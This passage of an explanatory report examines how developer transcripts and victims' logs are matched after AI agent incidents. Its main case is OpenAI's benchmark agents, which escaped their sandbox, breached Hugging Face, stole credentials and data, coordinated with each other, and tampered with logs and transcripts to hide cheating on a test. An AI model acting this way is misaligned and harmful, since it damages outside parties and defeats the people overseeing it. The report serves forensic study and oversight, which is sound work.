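# Checking Claims About AI Agent Incidents When the Developer and the Affected Party Hold Different Records

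## What the developer and the affected party can each see

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes many actions without a human approving each one. The tools let it run commands, fetch web pages and log in to services, and some of those actions reach other people's computers. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems without authorisation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases as a reason to describe agents more systematically in incident reports.

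After an incident, the developer (the organisation that runs the model and holds its logs) has a transcript of each agent run, containing the instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and results. The affected party, whose systems or data the agent reached, has telemetry, the records that computers make of their own activity, such as web requests and logins. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an observability gap, in which the affected party can see what an agent does but not the model calls behind it, while the company running the model can see the calls and the account that made them but not what happened outside its systems. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* in July 2026, it had more than 17,000 recorded events from an intruder but did not know which model had produced them, and the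 agents turned out to be OpenAI's.

Checking anyone's account of an incident like this means matching events in one party's records to events in the other's and explaining whatever does not match.

### One request, from prompt to server

In a hypothetical case, a developer testing an agent asks it for the 2019 list price of a discontinued pump valve. The manufacturer's website no longer shows that price. The agent guesses the address of an old price list on the manufacturer's server, requests it at 14:03:07, and receives a file that the manufacturer never meant to publish.

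The transcript starts with the task and any standing instructions, followed by the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) and then the tool call. Here, the chain of thought might include the observation that the 2020 list has a predictable address. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) analyzes the files that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, leaves on disk. It finds that OpenClaw's transcripts store each action as a call paired with a result. The call contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The result contains the same identifier, the output, an error flag and a time. In the valve case, the pair would contain the full web address and the text of the price list. So the developer has a copy of what left the manufacturer's server, and the manufacturer may badly want to know what that was.

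The machine running the agent also keeps records, and whoever operates the machine holds them. On one workstation, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) found traces of the coding agent Claude Code in six separate layers, including its process, its connection to the model provider, the command shells it ran and its configuration folders.

The request then leaves through an outbound gateway, which typically logs the time, the destination and perhaps the full address requested. Logs from gateways and other shared services often make it hard to tell which agent made a request. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, many of the company's research workloads shared one credential for an internal software-package service, so a log entry under that credential does not show which run made the request.

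For each request, the manufacturer's web server logs the arrival time, the source address, the path requested, a status code, the size of the reply and whatever name the client gave for itself. The log entry contains nothing about pumps, tasks or reasoning, and it may not even show that the client was an agent.

If a customer runs the agent on its own machines and only rents the model, the evidence is further divided between the customer and the company hosting the model. Chocron and colleagues assume that the host records the input, output, time, session identifier and account for every model call. It has no record of the customer's tools, or of any software that rewrites text on its way to the model. The customer holds the tool records, and may also be the one under suspicion.

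Other organisations also hold parts of the record. A cloud host has customer and connection records for the machines it rents out. A package registry has the account, time and file behind each upload, and a web archive may have a dated copy of a page that has since changed. For example, in September 2026 Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described how investigators followed a lead from a public URL-scanning service to a public link shortener, where agents had stored pieces of code. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched artifacts from its own investigation, but it had not known about the list of links, which had been public for over two months.

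### What an attribution claim bundles together

"That company's agent took our price list" is an attribution claim, a statement that a particular system, operator or person caused a particular event. It contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

| Question | Records that bear on it | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | Server, login and database logs; tool results | Affected party, developer |
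| Was it one actor? | Credentials, file names and habits that recur across entries; run identifiers | Both |
| Which operator? | Accounts and sessions tied to model calls; cloud customer records | Developer, cloud host |
| Which model? | Model name and version in the transcript; behaviour at the target | Developer, weakly the affected party |
| Did a human direct it? | Prompts, approvals, schedules, messages sent during the run | Developer or its customer |
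| Why? | The task, the chain of thought, the material the agent had read | Developer or its customer |
| What harm followed? | Data read or changed, repair costs, later copies | Affected party, developer, outside hosts |

The affected party's evidence is strongest on the first row and reasonably strong on the last, though its logs cover only its own systems. The manufacturer can show that its server sent the price list, but it would need the transcript or records from the host of the public file to show whether the agent then pasted the list there.

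Whether an incident had one actor depends on whether "actor" means one run, one model or one company. For example, two hundred runs of the same test, each in its own sandbox, might all request the same price list. They belong to one operator, but no single transcript covers them all.

Identifying the model from the target's side alone is harder, though researchers have made progress. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that make an agent supply revealing material before it gets what it requests, such as a written change record in return for credentials. They then picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness (the software that wraps a model and executes its tool calls) out of four 92% of the time. Agents told to give a false name were still partly identifiable from how they wrote. *Known By Their Actions* (2026)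 identified browser agents without such decoys, using their actions on web pages, with an F1 score (which penalises both wrong and missed identifications) of up to 96% across 14 models. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines page behaviour with network traces to tell agent systems apart.

Those numbers are impressive for evidence gathered from one side, but they come from favorable conditions. The decoys are purpose-built, and the browser study assumed that someone had already separated agents from humans and other bots. Someone investigating one odd request in an ordinary server's log has far less evidence. Even a perfect answer would identify only the model, which thousands of customers may rent, and not the operator.

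Gruber and Hilgert classify each action by its degree of human direction: directly instructed, derived by interpreting an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The valve request probably belongs in the second category, because someone asked for the price without asking the agent to guess at addresses. When an OpenClaw agent hands part of its work to a subordinate agent, the subordinate's transcript labels the task as coming from the "user", which a hurried reader could mistake for a human order. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy an agent had during the run. They want a record of the identity behind every tool call, since an agent may act with a particular person's permissions or with its own.

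The "why" row has the weakest evidence, even when the developer has every file on disk. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model provider sends back, but Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries instead of the verbatim text. Models' stated reasoning also often omits cues that shaped their answers. Running the agent again doesn't establish why it acted, because the same reminder request sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a notes file, even with conditions held as constant as the two researchers could manage.

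### Missing, altered, misdated and misread records

A record is missing if nobody made it, if it lacks a needed field, or if somebody deleted it. An altered record has changed since the system wrote it. A misdated record has the wrong time. A misread record is sound, but the person or program reading it draws a conclusion it does not support.

Retention limits are a common cause of missing records. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but lawmakers have deferred this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may pass before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually, and that the Act does not specify any fields for logging tool calls.

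A log entry that records only a shared network address can't show which customer or machine made the connection. Internet providers often put many customers behind a single public address and tell their connections apart by port number. Companies do the same with their own machines, so all the agents in a test may connect from one address. Durand (2011), in *Internet-Facing Server Logging*, therefore recommended that servers log the source port along with the address, and a timestamp accurate to the second from a traceable time source. An investigator needs both the port and the time, because the provider soon gives the same port to someone else. O'Reilly, writing for the same internet standards body, observed that servers do not routinely log the port, which makes it harder for police to identify suspects. An agent can also route its traffic through someone else's machine, in which case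 the log shows the address of a bystander.

Agents may try to alter their logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation that found OpenAI's agents trying to tamper with logs to disguise cheating on a test. One way to check for tampering is to compare two records written by separate parts of the system. Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. In OpenClaw, this check is possible for about a day, after which the runtime log is gone. Cryptographic methods can make later edits detectable if the developer set them up beforehand.

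Clock error is probably a more common problem. *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*, Kent and Souppaya's 2006 handbook for the US standards agency NIST, warns that each host stamps entries from its own internal clock, and that different logs may have no value in common to link them. Suppose the manufacturer's clock runs 90 seconds fast, so a valve request that arrives at 14:03:07 is logged at 14:04:37. A search within two seconds of the transcript's time will miss it and return other people's requests instead. Time zones can shift entries by whole hours, and some servers stamp a request when it arrives while others stamp it after they have answered it. The investigator can measure the gap using a few events that both parties can identify by other means. If five of them all differ by 90 seconds, the investigator can correct the rest.

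AI models now read the logs, and they can misread them too. Hugging Face used such models to analyse its 17,000 events in hours. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep to the evidence when they read saved runs of an agent doing simulated banking tasks. In one run, the agent paid a bill and cited "in-3" as its source for the account number. Only a separate table showed that "in-3" meant the bill. The researchers withheld that table and asked two models which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases, the question could not be answered without the table, so the right response was to decline. One of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet, named a source in 26 of those cases.

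It was correct in 22, so a spot check against the full record would have passed most of those answers even though nothing in the supplied evidence supported them. Both readers performed better with the table. The lesson for a real incident is to keep the table and to trace each finding back to a line in the log before repeating it.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose the clocks agree, and the manufacturer looks for the valve request in its log. Its server takes 200,000 requests a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so about 2.3 requests arrive every second, and a four-second window around 14:03:07 holds

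200,000 ÷ 86,400 × 4 ≈ 9.3 requests

by chance alone. Finding a request in the window is therefore worth almost nothing. There would nearly always be one, whether or not the agent had ever contacted the server.

If one request in 10,000 asks for that old price list (about 20 a day), the expected number of chance matches on both time and path is 9.3 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0009. An investigator would have to check roughly a thousand unrelated moments to expect one false match.

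Multiplying the two figures assumes that path and time are independent, meaning that requests for the price list are no more likely at 14:03 than at any other time. But if a search engine's crawler makes all 20 of the day's requests between 14:03 and 14:04, a four-second window in that minute holds about 1.3 of them, some 1,400 times the earlier figure. A link posted on a busy forum would have a similar effect, as would a batch of agents started together on the same task, which is a normal way to run a test.

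The match is also weaker evidence if the clocks might disagree. A possible difference of up to five minutes either way widens the window to ten minutes and raises the expected number of chance matches to about 0.14. Checking many entries weakens the match too, because a developer that compares 1,000 separate transcript entries against logs like this one should expect about one match by luck.

An unusual string avoids most of these problems. If the server's reply included a download code of ten random letters and digits, for example, the agent might send that code back with its next request. There are about 3.7 million billion such codes, so the chance that any of the 73 million requests in a year would contain that one by accident is about two in a hundred million. This calculation doesn't depend on any clock. A timestamp exact to the second would still match two or three requests on this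 server, and more on a busier one.

A matching key is a detail that appears in both sets of records and links them. Stolen credentials, file hashes and hostnames can all serve as keys, and credentials and a hostname connected OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. Chocron and colleagues propose creating keys deliberately. An authorised investigator places a distinctive string, such as a made-up returns code in a support message, where a suspect agent will read it. The company hosting the model then searches its logs for the string within a narrow time window. An operator who wants to hide can defeat this search by having software paraphrase everything before the model receives it, so the researchers also tested signals in the content itself, which the agent cannot lose without doing its task worse.

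A good key for matching the two sets of records is a string that is rare and that few people or agents had. A password already posted on the internet may be unique as text, but it is weak evidence of who used it because anyone could have copied it. Agents can also pass strings to each other. A matching string shows that the same text went through both systems, but tying it to one particular run requires more evidence, such as an entry in that run's transcript showing the string being sent.

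### Entries that match nothing

After the matching, some entries will be left over on both sides. These are only occasionally a sign of dishonesty.

Suppose the transcript shows a request for the price list but the manufacturer's log doesn't. The request may never have reached the manufacturer's server, because the gateway blocked it or answered it from a stored copy, or because the agent was using a simulated website inside the test. It may also have arrived, but the log had expired, had the wrong time or never covered that part of the site. The tool result can often narrow this down, since a block usually returns an error and a real reply contains the manufacturer's data.

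The reverse case, in which the affected party's log has entries with no counterpart in any transcript, is more worrying for that party. The entries may come from another intruder, or the developer may have searched too few transcripts or no longer have them all. The mismatch can also be innocent, because a single tool call can start a script that sends thousands of requests and may keep running after the agent has finished its turn. The transcript then contains the script and perhaps a summary of its output, but no line for each request. To reconcile the two records, somebody has to read the script and work out what traffic it would have produced.

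A report that no evidence was found needs the same care. Hugging Face wrote in July that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and separately that it had verified its published software as clean. The second statement reports a check of the software itself, while the first depends on what Hugging Face had examined by then and what its systems had logged. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the case, similarly notes that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs leaves open whether any data was taken.

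An empty log is stronger evidence that no access happened if the log was likely to have recorded one. Suppose the manufacturer thinks it equally likely that an agent did or did not take a second file in the past 90 days. If its logs cover the whole period and would catch 99% of such requests, finding no entry lowers the probability from 50% to about 1%. If the logs go back only 30 days, and the agent was equally likely to have taken the file on any of the 90 days, finding no entry lowers it only to about 40%. In both cases the manufacturer could truthfully announce that it had found no evidence of access.

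## Hugging Face and OpenAI: two investigations that met

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face could describe the break-in to its systems in some detail but could not identify the intruder. It reported that an autonomous agent system had got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread over a weekend into several internal clusters. Hugging Face thought the agents were using a harness built for security research, and that the model was either a hosted one that somebody had jailbroken or an open-weight one (which anyone can download) without restrictions. Its guess about the harness was close, since the agents were taking a security test, but it was wrong about the model. OpenAI was running the agents internally on two of its own models, one of them unreleased, with reduced safeguards.

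OpenAI did not know this either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the intruder only as an AI agent framework.

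### From a security test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could fetch software packages through OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. The agents used that server to post messages to each other and to reach the internet. OpenAI dates their first connection to an outside site in July to 00:06 UTC on the 8th.

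On 9 July, agents broke into an application for CyberGym, another security benchmark. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running the application on rented machines, and the agents used it as their base for the attack. The next day, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed writing, and posted them for the other agents. At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset that an agent had uploaded caused a Hugging Face machine to return its own configuration, including credentials. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines by 16:07, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several clusters. They then copied private benchmark files and source code. The last action Hugging Face recovered is from 14:14 on 13 July.

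The alert that started OpenAI's inquiry came six days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool picked up unusual use of identities tied to Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI treats as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym runs and began stopping them that evening. They had also traced an alert on 27 June to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised then that the run did not need to stop.

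So the discovery was partly luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, Hugging Face might have had the only open investigation for some time, without being able to name the agents' operator.

### The match on 20 July

While investigating how agents had stolen a signing key from Artifactory, OpenAI's staff found that the agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials, in one account on an outside storage platform that OpenAI's report calls "Organization 1". On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to get the credentials replaced, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response to the breach. Hugging Face added that it had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same storage account in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

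The credentials are the weakest of these three matching keys. Agents took some of their Hugging Face credentials from a public dataset, and OpenAI's report does not specify whether the two replaced credentials came from there or from inside Hugging Face's production systems. The agents also left stolen material in publicly accessible files in the storage account, and Swarm traces found Hugging Face keys in public web links two months later. Hugging Face had replaced the two credentials, but this proves little because it was also replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident, which seems about right.

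The hostname is much better evidence than a Hugging Face credential because it points to an operator. The name of one company's internal package server would not ordinarily appear in another company's breach. But it doesn't show who was attacking whom, because an outsider who had broken into OpenAI first could have carried the same name into Hugging Face. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the hostname, so Hugging Face may have had it in its logs on 16 July without recognising that it pointed to OpenAI.

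The two companies found the storage account separately. It belonged to a user of the platform whose credential had leaked into a public archive of pasted text, so other people could have used it, and an investigator who blamed the registered owner would have accused someone uninvolved. Still, between 9 and 13 July the account held both material from Hugging Face and material for attacking OpenAI's Artifactory, which is hard to explain unless one operation involved both companies.

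Together, the hostname and the account all but rule out two unrelated intruders having picked up the same leaked credentials. But all three keys would look the same if a single outsider had broken into both companies. Excluding that explanation required OpenAI's transcripts, which show its agents issuing the commands. The keys are not independent of each other, because the credentials were in the storage account and anyone who found the account would have had both. Multiplying the odds as in the valve example would therefore overstate the case.

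Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, because OpenAI uses a pseudonym for the storage platform and Hugging Face redacted credentials and hostnames from what it published. They have to rely on the fact that two companies with different interests agree about what they found. OpenAI had good reason to prefer another culprit, so its admission is hard to doubt.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the intrusion

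Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is the affected party's full account. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary at length. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, sorted into about 6,280 clusters of related actions.

The reconstruction started from logs on the hijacked CyberGym application at Modal. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of these logs while they were fighting off the intrusion. They matched the entries to shell commands and benchmark submissions, then compared them with Hugging Face's own logs from its dataset-processing machines and its API, the interface through which programs make requests.

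Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), gives the exact total as 17,613 actions, or about 2.8 per group. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures that add up to the same total, with 3,779 actions on 9 July, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. The 4,914 actions of the first two days, 28% of the total, all came before any Hugging Face machine had returned its configuration, so Hugging Face's production logs are little help in checking them.

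Two other parties do support it. OpenAI's timeline records agents running code in the Modal customer's application from 08:30 on 9 July. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the agent had used an endpoint a customer left open to anyone on the internet. Bubna added that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way".

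The first action in Hugging Face's record is from 02:28 that morning, six hours before OpenAI's record shows any code execution in the application and an hour before agents shared instructions for attacking it. This discrepancy need not be a clock error, because Hugging Face counted benchmark submissions as well as commands, and an agent could have sent the application ordinary submissions before working out how to run code there.

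The earliest step, the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, happened on machines whose logs only OpenAI had. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* repeats that OpenAI's models chained vulnerabilities together to get out. According to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, JFrog's chief technology officer, Yoav Landman, wrote that OpenAI's security team had shared its findings and that JFrog had then developed, validated and released fixes. Willison (2026), in a note on Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the release notes for the repaired version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. The flaws were evidently real, but JFrog's statement is not independent evidence of when agents used them, because OpenAI was running the exploited copy of Artifactory itself.

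### Hosted models that refused the work

The agents had encrypted much of their code and split it into pieces, so Hugging Face wanted AI models to help read it. It first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but it complained that their filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

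It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the encrypted code. Analysis agents running on the model also rebuilt the timeline, listed indicators of compromise (traces that others can search for in their own logs), and separated real damage from decoy activity.

Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials from leaving Hugging Face. The company did not yet know that OpenAI's agents had produced this evidence. If one of the hosted models had been OpenAI's and its filter had let the material through, the evidence would have gone to OpenAI. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to have their own capable model ready before an incident.

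How far to trust the model's output depends on the task. The result of deciphering largely shows whether it is correct, because a wrong key produces gibberish instead of a program that runs. But deciding that some activity was only a decoy is a judgement that needs checking against the log.

### Logs from a machine the intruder controlled

The agents had full control of the sandbox that supplied Hugging Face's logs, so they could have edited or deleted entries before anyone copied them. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, but that finding does not cover a Modal customer's application. The application was also open to the internet, so a stranger's activity could be mixed in with the agents'.

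The logs are incomplete as well. On 16 July, Hugging Face described analysing "the full attacker action log", but by 27 July it was describing actions "that we were able to recover" from some of the agent's logs. Agents also used other routes, including OpenAI's Artifactory, a public screenshot service and chains of shortened links. A log from one sandbox would miss much of that activity, so the count of 17,613 actions is best read as a minimum.

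Comparison with Hugging Face's platform logs resolves much of this. An agent could delete its own record of a request from the sandbox, but to hide that the request arrived, it would also have had to alter Hugging Face's API log. Material that neither company controls helps too. The security firm HiddenLayer spotted two public repositories that the agents were using to pass files during the incident, and its systems listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510. Copies made at the time can expose later changes. The collection of payloads in Swarm traces can be used in a similar way, though it was assembled two months afterwards.

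It is unclear whether Hugging Face obtained the logs lawfully. It called the operation a "counter-intervention", but its summary does not explain how staff entered the sandbox or mention permission from Modal or the customer. The endpoint was open, so staff may not have needed to break in. OpenAI also reports that the agents had connected the sandbox to Hugging Face's own private network on 12 July. But the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims pursuing an intruder, and an open endpoint does not clearly amount to authorisation. Consent from the customer would resolve most of the legal doubt.

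An American court might admit the logs even if there were doubts about how Hugging Face got them. The Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that the constitutional limits on searches bind the government and not private parties acting on their own. The analysis would change if investigators had asked Hugging Face to collect the logs, so it matters whether the company contacted law enforcement before or after retrieving them. A court would also want proof that the logs are what Hugging Face claims they are. The usual proof is a record of who copied the files and when, with a hash taken then so that anyone can check the copy later. Courts in other countries apply different rules.

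Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the same Act, and compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab. Hugging Face's logs would provide much of the evidence needed to prove access in such a case. They contain almost nothing about what anyone at OpenAI intended, which a prosecution would probably struggle to prove.

### Comparing the published accounts

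The main accounts came out over six weeks, and each drew on different records. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based theirs on OpenAI's transcripts.

| Account | Dates | Number of agents | Systems reached | Data taken | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | A weekend in July | A "swarm", no number | A processing machine, then several clusters | Some internal datasets, several credentials | None given |
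| Hugging Face, 27 July | 9–13 July | Refers to "the agent" | Outside sandbox, production machines, internal network, source control | Five customer datasets, search-query metadata, secrets | Stealing test solutions (inferred) |
| OpenAI, August | Internet access from 8 July; Hugging Face production systems 11–13 July | Two models, no total for the attack | 41 production workers, several clusters, private network, code repositories, messaging platform | Credentials, four private code repositories, benchmark files, dataset rows | Finding solutions to the test |
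| Greenblatt, 26 August | Mainly 7–13 July | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 in the attack | Message board, Hugging Face | Not the focus | Mainly understanding the automated scorer |

The two companies' figures are easier to reconcile once it is clear what each one counts. Hugging Face's 17,600 actions are log entries, most of which "failed" and "went nowhere", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's 41 workers are the Hugging Face machines on which agents ran code, and the 700 are separate agents that joined the attack. Dividing 17,600 actions by 700 agents gives about 25 each, but that average isn't meaningful because the sandbox logs miss agents that worked by other routes. Many agents sharing one sandbox look like a single intruder to the company under attack, which probably explains why Hugging Face wrote about "the agent".

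The dates are consistent once their different starting points are taken into account. Hugging Face's reconstruction spans about four and a half days. The opening of its timeline, which skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, refers to roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. OpenAI's record puts the first leak from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on 11 July, about 58 hours, or 2.4 days, before Hugging Face's last recorded action. This agreement is weaker evidence because OpenAI published a month later, after working with Hugging Face. The Decoder confused the two periods when it put all 17,600 actions into two and a half days.

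OpenAI also found earlier contact that Hugging Face's reconstruction does not cover. On 26 May, agents used exposed user tokens to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a relay there for reaching the internet. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July breach. An affected party that searched only the July logs would not find this earlier activity.

Hugging Face's July summary mostly covers customer data, while OpenAI's list includes Hugging Face's own code and secrets. The five customer datasets had names and files that suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. OpenAI describes a 731 MB private CyberGym file, a 16 MB CyberGym archive and rows from other protected datasets. These files and rows could all belong to the same five datasets, but neither company has published the datasets' names, so outsiders can't check.

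Hugging Face verified on 16 July that its published software was clean. OpenAI later reported that agents had modified a private source repository and opened a draft change, which was not merged or released. Both statements can be true, but OpenAI's report shows why clean published software was not evidence that the agents lacked write access. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* had warned against that inference.

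Hugging Face also reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets, whereas OpenAI describes an agent that "repurposed" a public dataset repository to hold stolen private data. These accounts are consistent if the agent created the repository itself, but if it belonged to a real user, Hugging Face's July assurance was too broad.

Two discrepancies about outside systems remain. The first is whether the Modal customer's endpoint required authentication. Bubna and the main text of OpenAI's report say it did not, but OpenAI's event table lists agents sharing an API key for the same application, and Willison's timeline mentions a weak key. The application may have issued keys without enforcing them. The second is how many other services the agents entered. The Decoder cites an OpenAI update about credentials on four other platforms, but the August report describes only the storage account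 and the Modal customer in detail. The agents may have logged in to the rest without getting any further.

The main conflict between the accounts is over the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred in July that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI gave the same explanation in its first account, on 21 July. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Greenblatt concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers, and turned their attention to the system that might catch them cheating.

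Hugging Face's logs cannot settle whether the agents were looking for the scorer or for answers, because either search would plausibly lead them to open the same benchmark datasets. The logs do show how the agents behaved. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. This suggests some care to avoid breaking things, which is consistent with either motive.

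## METR and Redwood Research: outside investigators inside the developer

The evidence that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer came from transcripts that only OpenAI held. Three outsiders read them on OpenAI's premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Greenblatt describes the process, including its mistakes, in enough detail for readers to judge how well this kind of investigation works.

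### What METR proposed and what OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July, the day before the two sides reached an agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expected all this to take weeks or months but accepted that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner.

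OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry with seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and the extent of the security compromise. Excluding the extent of the compromise matters most for reconciling the two companies' records, because Hugging Face's logs are most informative on that subject.

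The team did make progress on two parts of the attribution claim that Hugging Face could hardly investigate itself. It found that about 95% of the agents were running on OpenAI's unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that the agents were originally instructed to solve ExploitGym tasks using one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt. The human instructions therefore steered the agents away from Hugging Face, but once agents reached the message board, they also received assignments from each other, which they may have treated as instructions.

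### Finding the missing transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. The team asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. Most of those entries were fragments of files, and the team's software reassembled them into about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the team could not tell how many relevant runs the search had missed. The team could use the message board to check for missing runs. Some agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should contain the action that posted it.

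The team first tried this on its second visit, with 100 randomly chosen messages. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then ran a larger test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them, which suggested that the team had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

This test took very little effort and showed that most of the evidence was missing. On 3 August the team had proposed a broader dataset, but OpenAI had preferred to go ahead without it, as long as the report described the gap. After seeing the test results, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. Together with the earlier set, and allowing for overlap, the team then had about 1,300 transcripts.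 The additional transcripts also changed the findings, since the team learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully altered some tool calls in their own transcripts.

### Why one figure is 95% and the other 90%

The team then repeated the test with 100 new messages. An AI model searched the transcripts and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more it found the agent that probably wrote the message, or whose script sent it, but not the action. It could not trace the last one. (The published breakdown of these cases adds up to 101, a slip that makes no practical difference.)

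Greenblatt concludes that the agents in the dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. The first estimate reflects the 99 messages with an identified agent, and the second reflects the 93 with an identified action. The estimates differ because some transcripts are incomplete. Some stop early, and in one case the agent's message appeared on the board two hours after its transcript ended. Others are missing a section because the agent's container (the sealed-off software environment it worked in) reset to an earlier state. A reset erased that part of the transcript and the agent's recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent later found its own messages and reasoned that it did not remember sending them.

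A sample of 100 supports these figures only roughly. Suppose the agents in the dataset had really written 95% of the messages. The chance of identifying the agent behind at least 99 out of 100 would then be

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037,

or about 4%. The true share is therefore probably above 95%, but "well over" is a little stronger than the sample can support by itself. For the 93 located actions, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. The team also estimated the losses another way, from the length of the resets, and concluded that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. That fits.

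The sample is much weaker evidence about a small number of important agents. If missing agents wrote 1% of the 63,000 messages, a random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of their messages. A few agents mattered a great deal in this attack. One found the Hugging Face credentials, and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The test could also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, because the team drew its sample from the board and OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for it. OpenAI's original search for signs of intrusion may have caught some of those agents, but nobody has measured how many.

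### Rebuilding the clock

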